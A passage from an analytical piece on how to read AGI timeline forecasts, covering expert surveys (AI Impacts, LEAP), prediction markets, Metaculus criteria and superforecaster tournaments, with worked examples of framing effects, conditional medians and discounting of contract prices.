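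The alternative is to take the median probability for each year, which is not affected by how far the outlying answers are from the rest. Adamczewski chose this method, but he said he did so for convenience and had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

Both methods work poorly when respondents fall into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. In the published analysis, the average crosses 50% soon afterwards, in the 2110s. At that point it mostly combines the answers of people who are nearly sure that machines will be able to do every job and people who are nearly sure they won't, so few respondents hold the view the average seems to express.

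### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

AI Impacts put each timing question in two forms and assigned them at random. Half the respondents saw three probabilities and gave a number of years for each. The others saw three periods and gave a probability for each. Both groups described the same kind of curve, so their answers should have agreed if the wording made no difference. The table shows the median answers about HLMI from the 2023 survey.

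| What respondents saw | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of 10%, 50% and 90% | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Periods of 10, 20 and 40 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The first group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The second group gave it a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20, and 50% within 40.

A difference caused only by wording is called a framing effect. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different opinions. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016, 2022 and 2023, when asking about fixed periods always produced later forecasts. The pattern also holds for ordinary jobs. Adamczewski found that when people were asked how likely it was for retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%, but when others were asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85%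 gave an earlier year.

After fitting and averaging, the forecast wait for HLMI was 17 years in one form of the question and 34 in the other. AI Impacts combined all the answers and got 24 years, or 2047. If it had used only one form, the same survey would have produced a headline date of about 2040 or about 2057.

The survey can't show why this happens. People may base their answers on the numbers in the question. A respondent asked about 10, 20 and 40 years can enter a low chance for all three, but one asked for the year when HLMI has a 90% chance must name a year, even if they doubt that HLMI will ever be that likely. If so, neither form of the question reveals a date the respondent already had in mind, and many may not have had one.

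AI Impacts deserves credit for making the problem visible. A survey that asked the question in only one form would have had the same weakness, but its cleaner result would have hidden it.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest gap in the survey is between HLMI, which is about tasks, and FAOL, which is about the occupations those tasks make up. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and even larger in the two earlier surveys.

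| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both milestones, so the later date for FAOL should not reflect how slowly businesses adopt new machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, gives that explanation, saying that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

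Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents were asked to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for automating all jobs. That is a guess, but a survey could test it by changing the order of the questions.

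A third set of answers gives some support to the HLMI estimate. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The calculation ignores any acceleration and covers single fields of AI research, so it can't show which milestone the researchers had judged better.

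Readers rarely hear about the disagreement. Grace and her colleagues gave both milestones similar prominence, but Adamczewski found that the HLMI results had been far more widely reported. The October 2025 PYMNTS news story *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is typical in giving one date. Its headline also leaves out the 50%, so a reader can't tell whether 2047 is the earliest plausible date or the expected one. A journalist could have used the other milestone from the same data to report that experts don't expect machines to be able to do every job until the next century.

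### Giving two points

Adamczewski addressed this by treating the two milestones as two ways of asking about one event and combining them. The table compares his result with his rerun of the original method, which puts FAOL in 2110 rather than the published 2116.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
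| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined analysis changes what the year in the headlines means. The original analysis gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047, while the combined one gives full automation only a 20% chance by 2048.

The new dates partly reflect choices of method, though, so they aren't simply a correction of the old ones. The combined 80% date is 2103, earlier than the 80% date for either milestone on its own. Merging the milestones alone should give a date between the two. The combined date is earlier because Adamczewski also switched from average to median probabilities, which keeps the most sceptical respondents from pushing it later. So 2103 depends largely on the choice he was least confident in. Combining the milestones is also debatable, and he was only moderately confident about it. Someone who thinks a job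 involves more than its list of tasks has a reason to keep them apart.

His advice about presentation doesn't depend on those choices. He recommends never reducing the survey to the year with a 50% chance. A short summary should give two points, in this case that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. This is barely longer than a summary with one year, and it shows that the experts' uncertainty spans more than half a century.

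If there is room, he would also report how far the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. This disagreement is different from each expert's own uncertainty, since experts could all be unsure yet give similar answers, or all be confident about different dates. The survey shows a good deal of both disagreement and individual uncertainty.

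### Old answers in new headlines

The PYMNTS story described the survey as released "this month". The journal article did come out that month, but the researchers had answered the survey two years earlier, in October 2023.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. The median reflects what the researchers thought 21 months before it was published, and their views may have changed in that time. The 2047 date for HLMI is older still, and anyone quoting it should first look up the 2024 survey's HLMI and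 FAOL dates.

### A panel that forecasts its own votes

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

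Surveying the same people again can show small changes of opinion. In its first wave, in summer 2025, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. It asked again in spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute had surveyed a new sample each time, changes this small could easily have come from different people replying.

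The answers to another question in the first wave were misreported. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each as the best match when that time came. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results in November 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The experts had forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was.

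Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, used a volcano to show that a person's forecast of how many experts will say an event has happened can differ from the probability that person gives the event. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, erupted between now and then. Volcanologists will know, so the percentage will be close to 0 or 100. A person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might reasonably answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

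Whether such answers can be turned into probabilities depends partly on how the organisers score them. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by probability, and the person who believes 51% should answer 51%. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is the median outcome, which for that person is 100%. LEAP scored by squared error, so the 23% would have been a fair report of the experts' probabilities if they had all worked out the best answer and expected the future panel to be unanimous and right.

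titotal, who had criticised the AI 2027 timelines model, showed what happens when an expert expects the panel to be fallible. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected vote for "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

So this expert should answer 36%, or 20% if the scoring were proportional. Readers can learn little about an expert's own belief from the published figure alone. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, their probability p of rapid progress would satisfy 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, which makes p about 4%. An expert who gave the same answer but trusted the panel completely would put the probability at 23%.

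Averaging the responses assumes that everyone answered the question they were asked. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and he was probably not the only one, so the published average mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

After titotal and Bouchard raised the problem, the institute changed its wording in early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but it can count the panelists' votes, score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. It also trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. A member who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what the others will say. The institute added that the report's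 main findings rested on many other questions.

These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify reporting the answers as the experts' own beliefs. titotal suggested asking each expert for their own probability for each scenario and then for a forecast of the vote, though only the forecast can be scored. The extra question would lengthen an already long survey, but it would have prevented the mistake.

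Bouchard's first objection had been to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots make coffee. Because no scenario had AI barely advancing, respondents may have treated the slow one as the minimum and moved their answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching". Because the survey used only one version of the question, neither side can show how much the scenarios moved the answers.

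Bouchard had an example of how large such effects can be, from the institute's earlier work. In 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the institute showed people the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The report's author thought this was a special difficulty in measuring very small probabilities, and AI Impacts has said it knows of only one such result. Forecasts of AGI rarely involve probabilities that small, so the AI Impacts factor of two is a better guide to how wording affects a timeline.

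### The median behind LEAP's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave of its survey, in April and May 2026. Its article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a different definition with a much higher bar, requiring AI to exceed the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

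The panel is again the judge, but this time panelists gave a probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists also gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

The article's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI but leaves out the condition, which is stated in the text below it. Without the condition, the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. For someone who answered exactly as the median expert did, the unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between the two published years gives 2057. A lognormal curve through the same points gives a year between 2056 and 2058, depending on which quartile sets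 its spread.

The two published medians may not describe any one expert, because the institute took one over everyone's probabilities and the other over everyone's years. Suppose there are only three experts, who put the chance that the panel will agree before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 60%. Their median years, if it does agree by then, are 2036, 2050 and 2060, in some order. The published summary is "80%, and 2050 if it happens" however these are paired, but the experts' unconditional medians depend on who holds which view.

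| Chance before 2100 | Conditional median, first case | Unconditional median | Conditional median, second case | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 | 2050 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 80% | 2036 | 2038 | 2060 | 2068 |
| 60% | 2060 | 2082 | 2050 | 2066 |

The middle expert's unconditional median is 2050 in the first case and 2066 in the second. Combining the published medians gives 2056 in both. The institute could remove this uncertainty by calculating each expert's unconditional median before taking the middle one. Until it does, "the later 2050s" is a reasonable estimate, but "2057" would be too exact.

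The date also marks when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after AGI arrives. This is partly why it is hard to compare with the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. The panelists also answered two and a half years later, after a period of fast progress. Yet their unconditional median is about ten years later than the survey's 2047. Different respondents, a different question format and the wait for a majority to agree could all contribute to the gap.

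### Checks for any survey

A survey's headline and summary rarely contain enough to judge a date, but its questionnaire and results tables usually do, and a reader can learn a lot from them in half an hour.

- **Read the question as respondents saw it.** Look for the definition of the milestone, any instruction about adoption or disruption, and the questions that came just before. If the report paraphrases the question in two ways, trust neither until you have found the original.
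- **Work out what each percentage counts.** It could be a probability, a share of the respondents or a forecast of a vote. "Half of experts expect AGI by 2040" and "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2040" can both be true of one survey and false of another.
- **Look for two questions that should agree.** The gap between them is a rough measure of how much the wording matters. If the organisers used only one form, the gap is unknown, and the AI Impacts results suggest allowing for a factor of two in the waiting time.
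- **Compare the large milestone with the small ones.** Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The 32 specific tasks that appeared in both, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers' view of AI in general had changed much more than their view of what it would soon be able to do, which is a reason to give the large shift less weight.
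- **Ask what a shaded band shows.** AI Impacts drew a narrower band around its 2023 curve than around the 2022 one. The researchers hadn't come closer to agreeing. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents.
- **Find out how much thought went into the answers.** A researcher who spends a quarter of an hour on dozens of questions can give only a first impression of each. Even LEAP's monthly format doesn't guarantee more. Todd, who sits on the panel, described his own forecasts for it as "rushed".

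## Judging prediction markets, forecasting platforms and superforecasters

AI Impacts offered researchers $50 to answer its survey, however carefully they chose their dates. Prediction markets, forecasting websites and forecasting tournaments try to get better forecasts by rewarding people who turn out to be right. This works well for next month's election, because the result is soon known, but less well for AGI, because forecasters may die before the outcome is known and someone has to define in advance what would count as its arrival.

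### What a market price means

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 44 cents, someone who gives the event a 60% chance expects to gain 16 cents on each one, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who gives it a 30% chance bets against it and pushes the price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and people read it as a probability. But traders influence the price in proportion to their stakes, so one rich enthusiast can outweigh ten better-informed people who bet cautiously.

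*When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the website of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, lists real-money contracts from the exchange Kalshi. Around April 2026, their prices implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The contracts pay if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source used to verify the outcome. The 44% is therefore the implied chance that OpenAI makes such an announcement before 2030. OpenAI could build something most people would call AGI and not announce it, or announce AGI early to impress investors. In either case, traders who judged the technology correctly could lose money.

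### What a long wait does to the price

Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2035 if AGI exists by then, and the true chance is 50%. The average payout is 50 cents, but it is nine years away. A buyer who can earn 4% interest elsewhere could turn 35 cents into 50 cents over the same period, so the contract is worth only about 35 cents today:

0.50 / 1.04^9.07 ≈ 0.35

A reader who took the price for a probability would see 35%, even if every trader believed 50%.

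The bet against AGI loses value in the same way. In a typical market, somebody betting on the event and somebody betting against it put up $1 between them. With a true chance of 50%, each side is worth 35 cents and the two together are worth 70 cents, so people who know the true chance have no reason to put up the full dollar. They would bet on AGI only if the price fell below 35 cents and against it only if the price rose above 65 cents, and would not trade at prices in between.

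If a trader gives the event probability p, and $1 paid at the end is worth d today (0.70 in this case), the trader buys when the price is below p·d and bets against the event when the price is above 1 − (1 − p)·d.

| Trader's probability | Buys below | Bets against above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 cents | 33 cents |
| 50% | 35 cents | 65 cents |
| 90% | 63 cents | 93 cents |

The first row is the most troubling. An event with a 5% chance can trade at 30 cents for years. Betting against it at that price costs 70 cents and returns 95 cents on average, but that works out at only about 3.4% a year, less than the bank pays. Long-dated prices can therefore make unlikely events look much too likely. Some exchanges remove the distortion by paying interest on the money they hold, so a reader should check whether the exchange does this before quoting a long-dated price.

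The effect is smaller for the OpenAI contracts because they end sooner. If traders earned no interest on their stakes, a price of 44 cents on the contract with less than four years to run would fit any belief from about 35% to 51%. A price of 15 cents on the contract with about eight months to run would fit beliefs from 13% to 15%.

Traders can sell a contract before it pays out. Someone who expects good news about AI can buy today and sell next month, so even the price of a long-dated contract can react to events. But their profit depends on what others will believe next month, so the price partly reflects guesses about other traders' opinions.

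### Who trades, and what the winnings would buy

RAND's 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warns that people with stakes in AI companies may gain from moving a market's price to influence how the public sees AI timelines. This is easier in a thin market, one with little money in it. If only $2,000 of offers stood between 30 and 50 cents, a $2,000 purchase would raise the price by 20 points, and journalists might report the jump as a change in expert opinion. Other traders would normally profit at the manipulator's expense by betting against the move. On a nine-year contract, though, they might earn less that way than by keeping their money in the bank, so the false price could stand.

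Short-term contracts attract much more money than long-term ones. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI*, a column for the technology news site The Information, that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Insider betting is unfair to other traders, but it can make prices more accurate, because employees who know a release date bet on the right outcome. Nobody has comparable inside knowledge of when AGI will arrive in the 2030s.

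AGI also affects what a trader's winnings are worth. They would be worthless if it killed everyone, and worth little if it made goods nearly free. In the 2035 example, a trader who expects money to be useless in half of the futures that contain AGI would value the contract at 17 or 18 cents, although their probability is still 50%. By contrast, an office worker who fears losing their job to AI might overpay for a contract that pays out in that case, as insurance. The net effect on the price depends on which kind of trader has more money in the market, which can't be determined from the price alone.

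### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting website where nobody buys or sells anything, though reports often list it among the prediction markets. For a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution and can revise it at any time. The site combines each person's latest distribution into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent ones. Confident users can't buy extra influence as they could in a market.

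Users earn points according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. The site uses a logarithmic rule, under which honesty is the best policy. Suppose somebody believes an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability q. Their average score is

0.3 ln(q) + 0.7 ln(1 − q)

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a logarithmic score of −0.61 if they report 30%, −0.69 if they report 50%, and −0.76 if they report 10%. No other report beats 30%. The site also ranks its users, which restores some of the incentive to exaggerate in order to stand out, as forecasters do in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model.

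Metaculus awards points only when a question resolves. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) closes on 1 January 2200. One of the site's scores, the spot score, uses only the forecasts that stood at a single moment, which for this question was 20 January 2020, two days after it opened. Later updates do not affect that score. People who keep revising their AGI forecasts on Metaculus presumably do so more out of interest in the subject, or to look sensible in public, than for points.

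The community median for the site's harder question, on "general" AI, has moved back and forth.

| Snapshot | Median for general AI | 25% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 | June 2045 |
| Mid to late 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 | October 2036 |

The first row, which labels the two outer dates as quartiles, comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus prints these dates in brackets after the median without that label, so a reader could easily mistake them for an 80% interval or wider, but the range between them contains only half of the probability. In the latest snapshot, the community gave general AI a one in four chance of arriving before late March 2028 and the same chance of arriving after October 2036.

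In 2020 the median was about fifty years away. It moved three years later during 2025, then two and a half years earlier in 2026. 80,000 Hours still gave it as 2033 in February 2026, so the recent shift came in the same months that Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their dates earlier.

### The written criteria set the date

A forecasting site needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether an event has happened. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the Metaculus question, because Manifold, a site where people bet play money, runs a copy of it. One unified system must meet all four:

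- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and with people and try to unmask it.
- It can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions in many fields, and scores at least 75% in every field.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a set of programming tests, counting only its top answer.

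The criteria for "weakly general" AI are easier. They include a less demanding Turing test, a good score on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The median moved by six weeks, from 17 October 2027 in late October 2025 to 3 September 2027 in the latest snapshot. The median for general AI moved by two and a half years over the same period, so forecasters changed their minds mainly about the harder criteria.

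Requiring every condition at once makes the date later than it would be for any one of them alone. If each of four conditions had an 80% chance of being met by a certain year, and they were independent, the chance of all four being met would be only 41%. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the real figure would be somewhere between 41% and 80%. The slowest condition matters most, and here it may be the model car, so someone planning for AI that does office work could be using a date that depends on robots.

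80,000 Hours argues that the definition is too strict in one way, because robotics lags behind, and too lenient in another, because it doesn't require AI to work on long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. RAND's reviewers raise only the second problem. They argue that a platform has to narrow AGI to something it can check, that narrow targets are easier to reach, and that the resulting dates are probably too early. That is plausible in general, but the Ferrari condition is also narrow and makes the definition stricter, while LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work entirely. The bias from narrowing therefore depends on which tasks the question's author includes.

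The question's resolution rules could also move the date. A demonstration of all four abilities would settle it, as would a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The official date is when somebody first describes the system in public, and a company might have been using it privately for months by then.

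Dates from different Metaculus questions fit together only loosely. In the latest snapshot, 357 people forecast a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, and the two forecasts came from different crowds, with about 1,900 people answering the general AI question, so it is unreliable to combine dates from the site as though they came from a single model.

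Manifold's play-money bets have a similar oddity. The average forecast was 2036 for its copy of the general AI question and 2046 for *AGI When?*, which requires only a high-quality Turing test. The general AI question requires a Turing test and more, so its date should not be ten years earlier. The copy had only 23 traders, against about 1,100 for *AGI When?*, and the two snapshots may come from different months. Both figures are means, so a few very late guesses may also explain part of the gap.

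Written criteria at least make it possible to score a forecast. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on a Korean blog, looks at the nine predictions in this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition, and Lee points out that nobody will know how to score it a year from now. Assembling a model Ferrari may be a strange test of intelligence, but two people who disagree about AGI can still agree on whether the model has been assembled.

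### How a forecaster becomes a superforecaster

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which research teams forecast world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. The agency scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. After two years the Good Judgment Project, co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four teams. The project called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. They kept beating their peers the next year, so their success was more than luck.

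*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of the project's participants. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only about three percentage points on average, and by one point among trained participants who worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year. These results are excellent by the standards of research on human judgement.

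The same study tested forecasters under conditions very different from those of an AGI forecast. They answered 344 questions over three seasons of about nine months each, learned the answers within months, and could adjust. They could also revise their forecasts, and accuracy rose as news came in. Someone who forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2060 gets no such feedback and makes the forecast when the least is known. Superforecasters are also good at looking for similar past events and asking how often they led to the outcome in question. This helps with elections and wars, but people disagree about which past events resemble the arrival of AGI.

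Superforecasters lack evidence that their advantage holds over a horizon fifty times longer than that of the questions they have been tested on, in a field where most of them are amateurs. But AI researchers, company leaders and market traders have no long record of checked forecasts over decades either, so this doesn't make them better forecasters. Some of what superforecasters do well, like giving small probabilities when they mean them, should be useful on any question.

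In its second and third years, the project also compared a market, in which some participants traded, with probabilities that others stated directly. The market was more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than a combination that gave extra weight to better forecasters and pushed the result further from 50%. That combination's lead was largest on longer-running questions. The comparison was not quite fair, since some of the people stating probabilities worked in teams and none of the traders did, and the market did not use real money. Still, it suggests that trading adds little beyond what a good method of combining forecasts can provide.

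For questions too distant to check, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. On questions with known answers, it produced forecasts as accurate as ordinary scoring did. In a later study about the effects of COVID-19 policies, only 12 of the 19 participants who answered a follow-up survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. Some thought they could guess the other group's bias. Reciprocal scoring also can't penalise an error that both groups share, and shared error is the main worry with AGI forecasts.

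### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Over the four months ending on 31 October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which later created LEAP, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophes and the developments that might lead to them. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally studied another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If superforecasters and experts disagreed only because they knew different things, this process was a good way to bring their forecasts closer together.

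Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timing results with the institute, reports the answers to two main questions. The first was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book on superintelligence, was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The second was when "advanced AI" would arrive, under criteria much like those on Metaculus.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date of advanced AI | 5% and 95% dates |
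|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 | 2035 and 2120 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 | 2029 and 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 | 2029 and 2100 |

Only 27 to 34 of the superforecasters and 12 to 24 of the experts answered each of these questions. The last row rests on five AI experts for the Bostrom question and nine for the date, so one person changing their mind could have moved it noticeably. The superforecasters' figures would have moved less.

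The tournament's definition of advanced AI differs in one important way from the Metaculus one, although 80,000 Hours treats them as the same. The tournament required the system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model Ferrari, which should have been easier. Yet the superforecasters' median was 2060 when the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The definitions can't explain this 20-year gap, since the easier one should have produced the earlier date. The gap more likely reflects who was answering, because Metaculus draws people with an unusual interest in AI.

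After four months of discussion the two groups still disagreed, and by more on AI than on any other subject. In its notes, one team attributed its own split to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members with early dates pointed to the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had not come true. Others argued that the current methods had limits that more computing power would not remove. Both sides had the same facts but disputed which ones should count as precedent. RAND's reviewers take the persistent disagreement as a sign that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to transformative events. Selection could equally explain the disagreement, if the experts had joined their fields because they were already worried.

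A survey after the tournament shows how much the superforecasters' answers depended on the definition. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or causes an equally profound change. In the tournament, superforecasters who also took this survey had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Their later probability was lower, despite the extra twenty years, because the new definition was much more demanding. The later survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and it ran between November 2022 and February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, though that should have raised the estimate.

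### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved, and AI progressed faster than the forecasters, particularly the superforecasters, had expected. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computation used to train AI have already proved wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute published its own scoring in 2025. In July of that year, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. The institute had also asked how well the best AI would do by mid-2025 on three tests, including the exam-style questions in the Metaculus criteria. The superforecasters gave the outcomes on these three tests and the Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%,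 and the experts gave them 24.6%. But across the tournament's questions on all subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The experts' lead on AI is real but smaller than four results might suggest, because the same surge in AI progress drove all four. They are closer to one test than four, and the surge surprised the experts too. The scores don't directly test the 2060 or 2046 dates, but they weaken the reasoning behind the later one. Hadshar describes an exercise that fed the superforecasters' forecasts about computing into Cotra's model and got about a 3% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2050 that enough computation for transformative AI would be attainable. These figures are close to the superforecasters' direct answers about Bostrom and AGI, but this agreement is weak support because some of their forecasts about computing have already failed.

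The claim that "superforecasters expect AGI in 2060" rests on a tournament whose superforecasters stopped updating a month before ChatGPT came out. They gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters who also fit the word "superforecaster", gave 31%. The two percentages refer to different events, and Samotsvety's was a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who had experts to consult. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI than the tournament's superforecasters, but its members were also more likely to have been drawn to the subject because they already thought it was important.

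### Comparing the methods

The table compares the three methods with the expert surveys. A particular market, website or panel may differ from others of its type. LEAP, for example, differs by paying for accuracy.

| Method | Incentive | Sample | Definition | Horizon | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-money markets | Profit, less the interest lost while waiting | Anyone with money, counted by the size of their stake | Whatever a contract can settle, such as a company's announcement | Best over months; prices lose meaning over many years | Unlikely distant events can look too likely; interested traders can move thin markets |
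| Metaculus | Points and rank, once a question resolves | Volunteers, often keen on AI | A checklist of tests | Any date, though scores may have to wait until 2200 | Probably early because of who takes part; the checklist can push either way |
| Superforecasters | Prizes and reputation | A few dozen people with proven accuracy on short questions | Set by the organisers | Proven over about nine months | Too slow on AI in 2022 |
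| Expert surveys | Usually none for accuracy | Up to thousands of researchers, of whom most don't reply | Broad, such as all tasks or all occupations | Decades, with nothing checked in between | Wording can double the wait; dates may stay 15 to 25 years ahead whenever the survey runs |

The last entry in the table comes from RAND's reviewers, who say that the pattern rests on a small set of old predictions. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and the human researchers then checked and revised it. The review is not a systematic search of the literature, but its broad description of the methods is sound, and it sensibly suggests using all of them to forecast intermediate milestones. A market can pay out on a question that resolves in a year, and superforecasters get the feedback they are used to. But someone then has to argue for what the milestone implies about AGI.

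Forecasts of different events can give similar probabilities. Drawing a straight line between the lower quartile and the median in the latest Metaculus snapshot gives roughly a 40% chance of general AI before 2030. The OpenAI contract was at 44% for the same deadline. These figures don't independently confirm each other, because the Metaculus question depends on a robot that can build a model car, while the OpenAI contract depends on a company's press release.

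Surveys, markets and models are less independent of one another than the reviewers suggest. The reviewers place more weight on the fact that all three have moved towards earlier dates, and say that consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. But one team in the 2022 tournament explained its forecast by citing Cotra's model, the Metaculus medians and the AI Impacts survey, and argued that it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had thought about the question for longer.

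## Checking the record for optimism and pessimism

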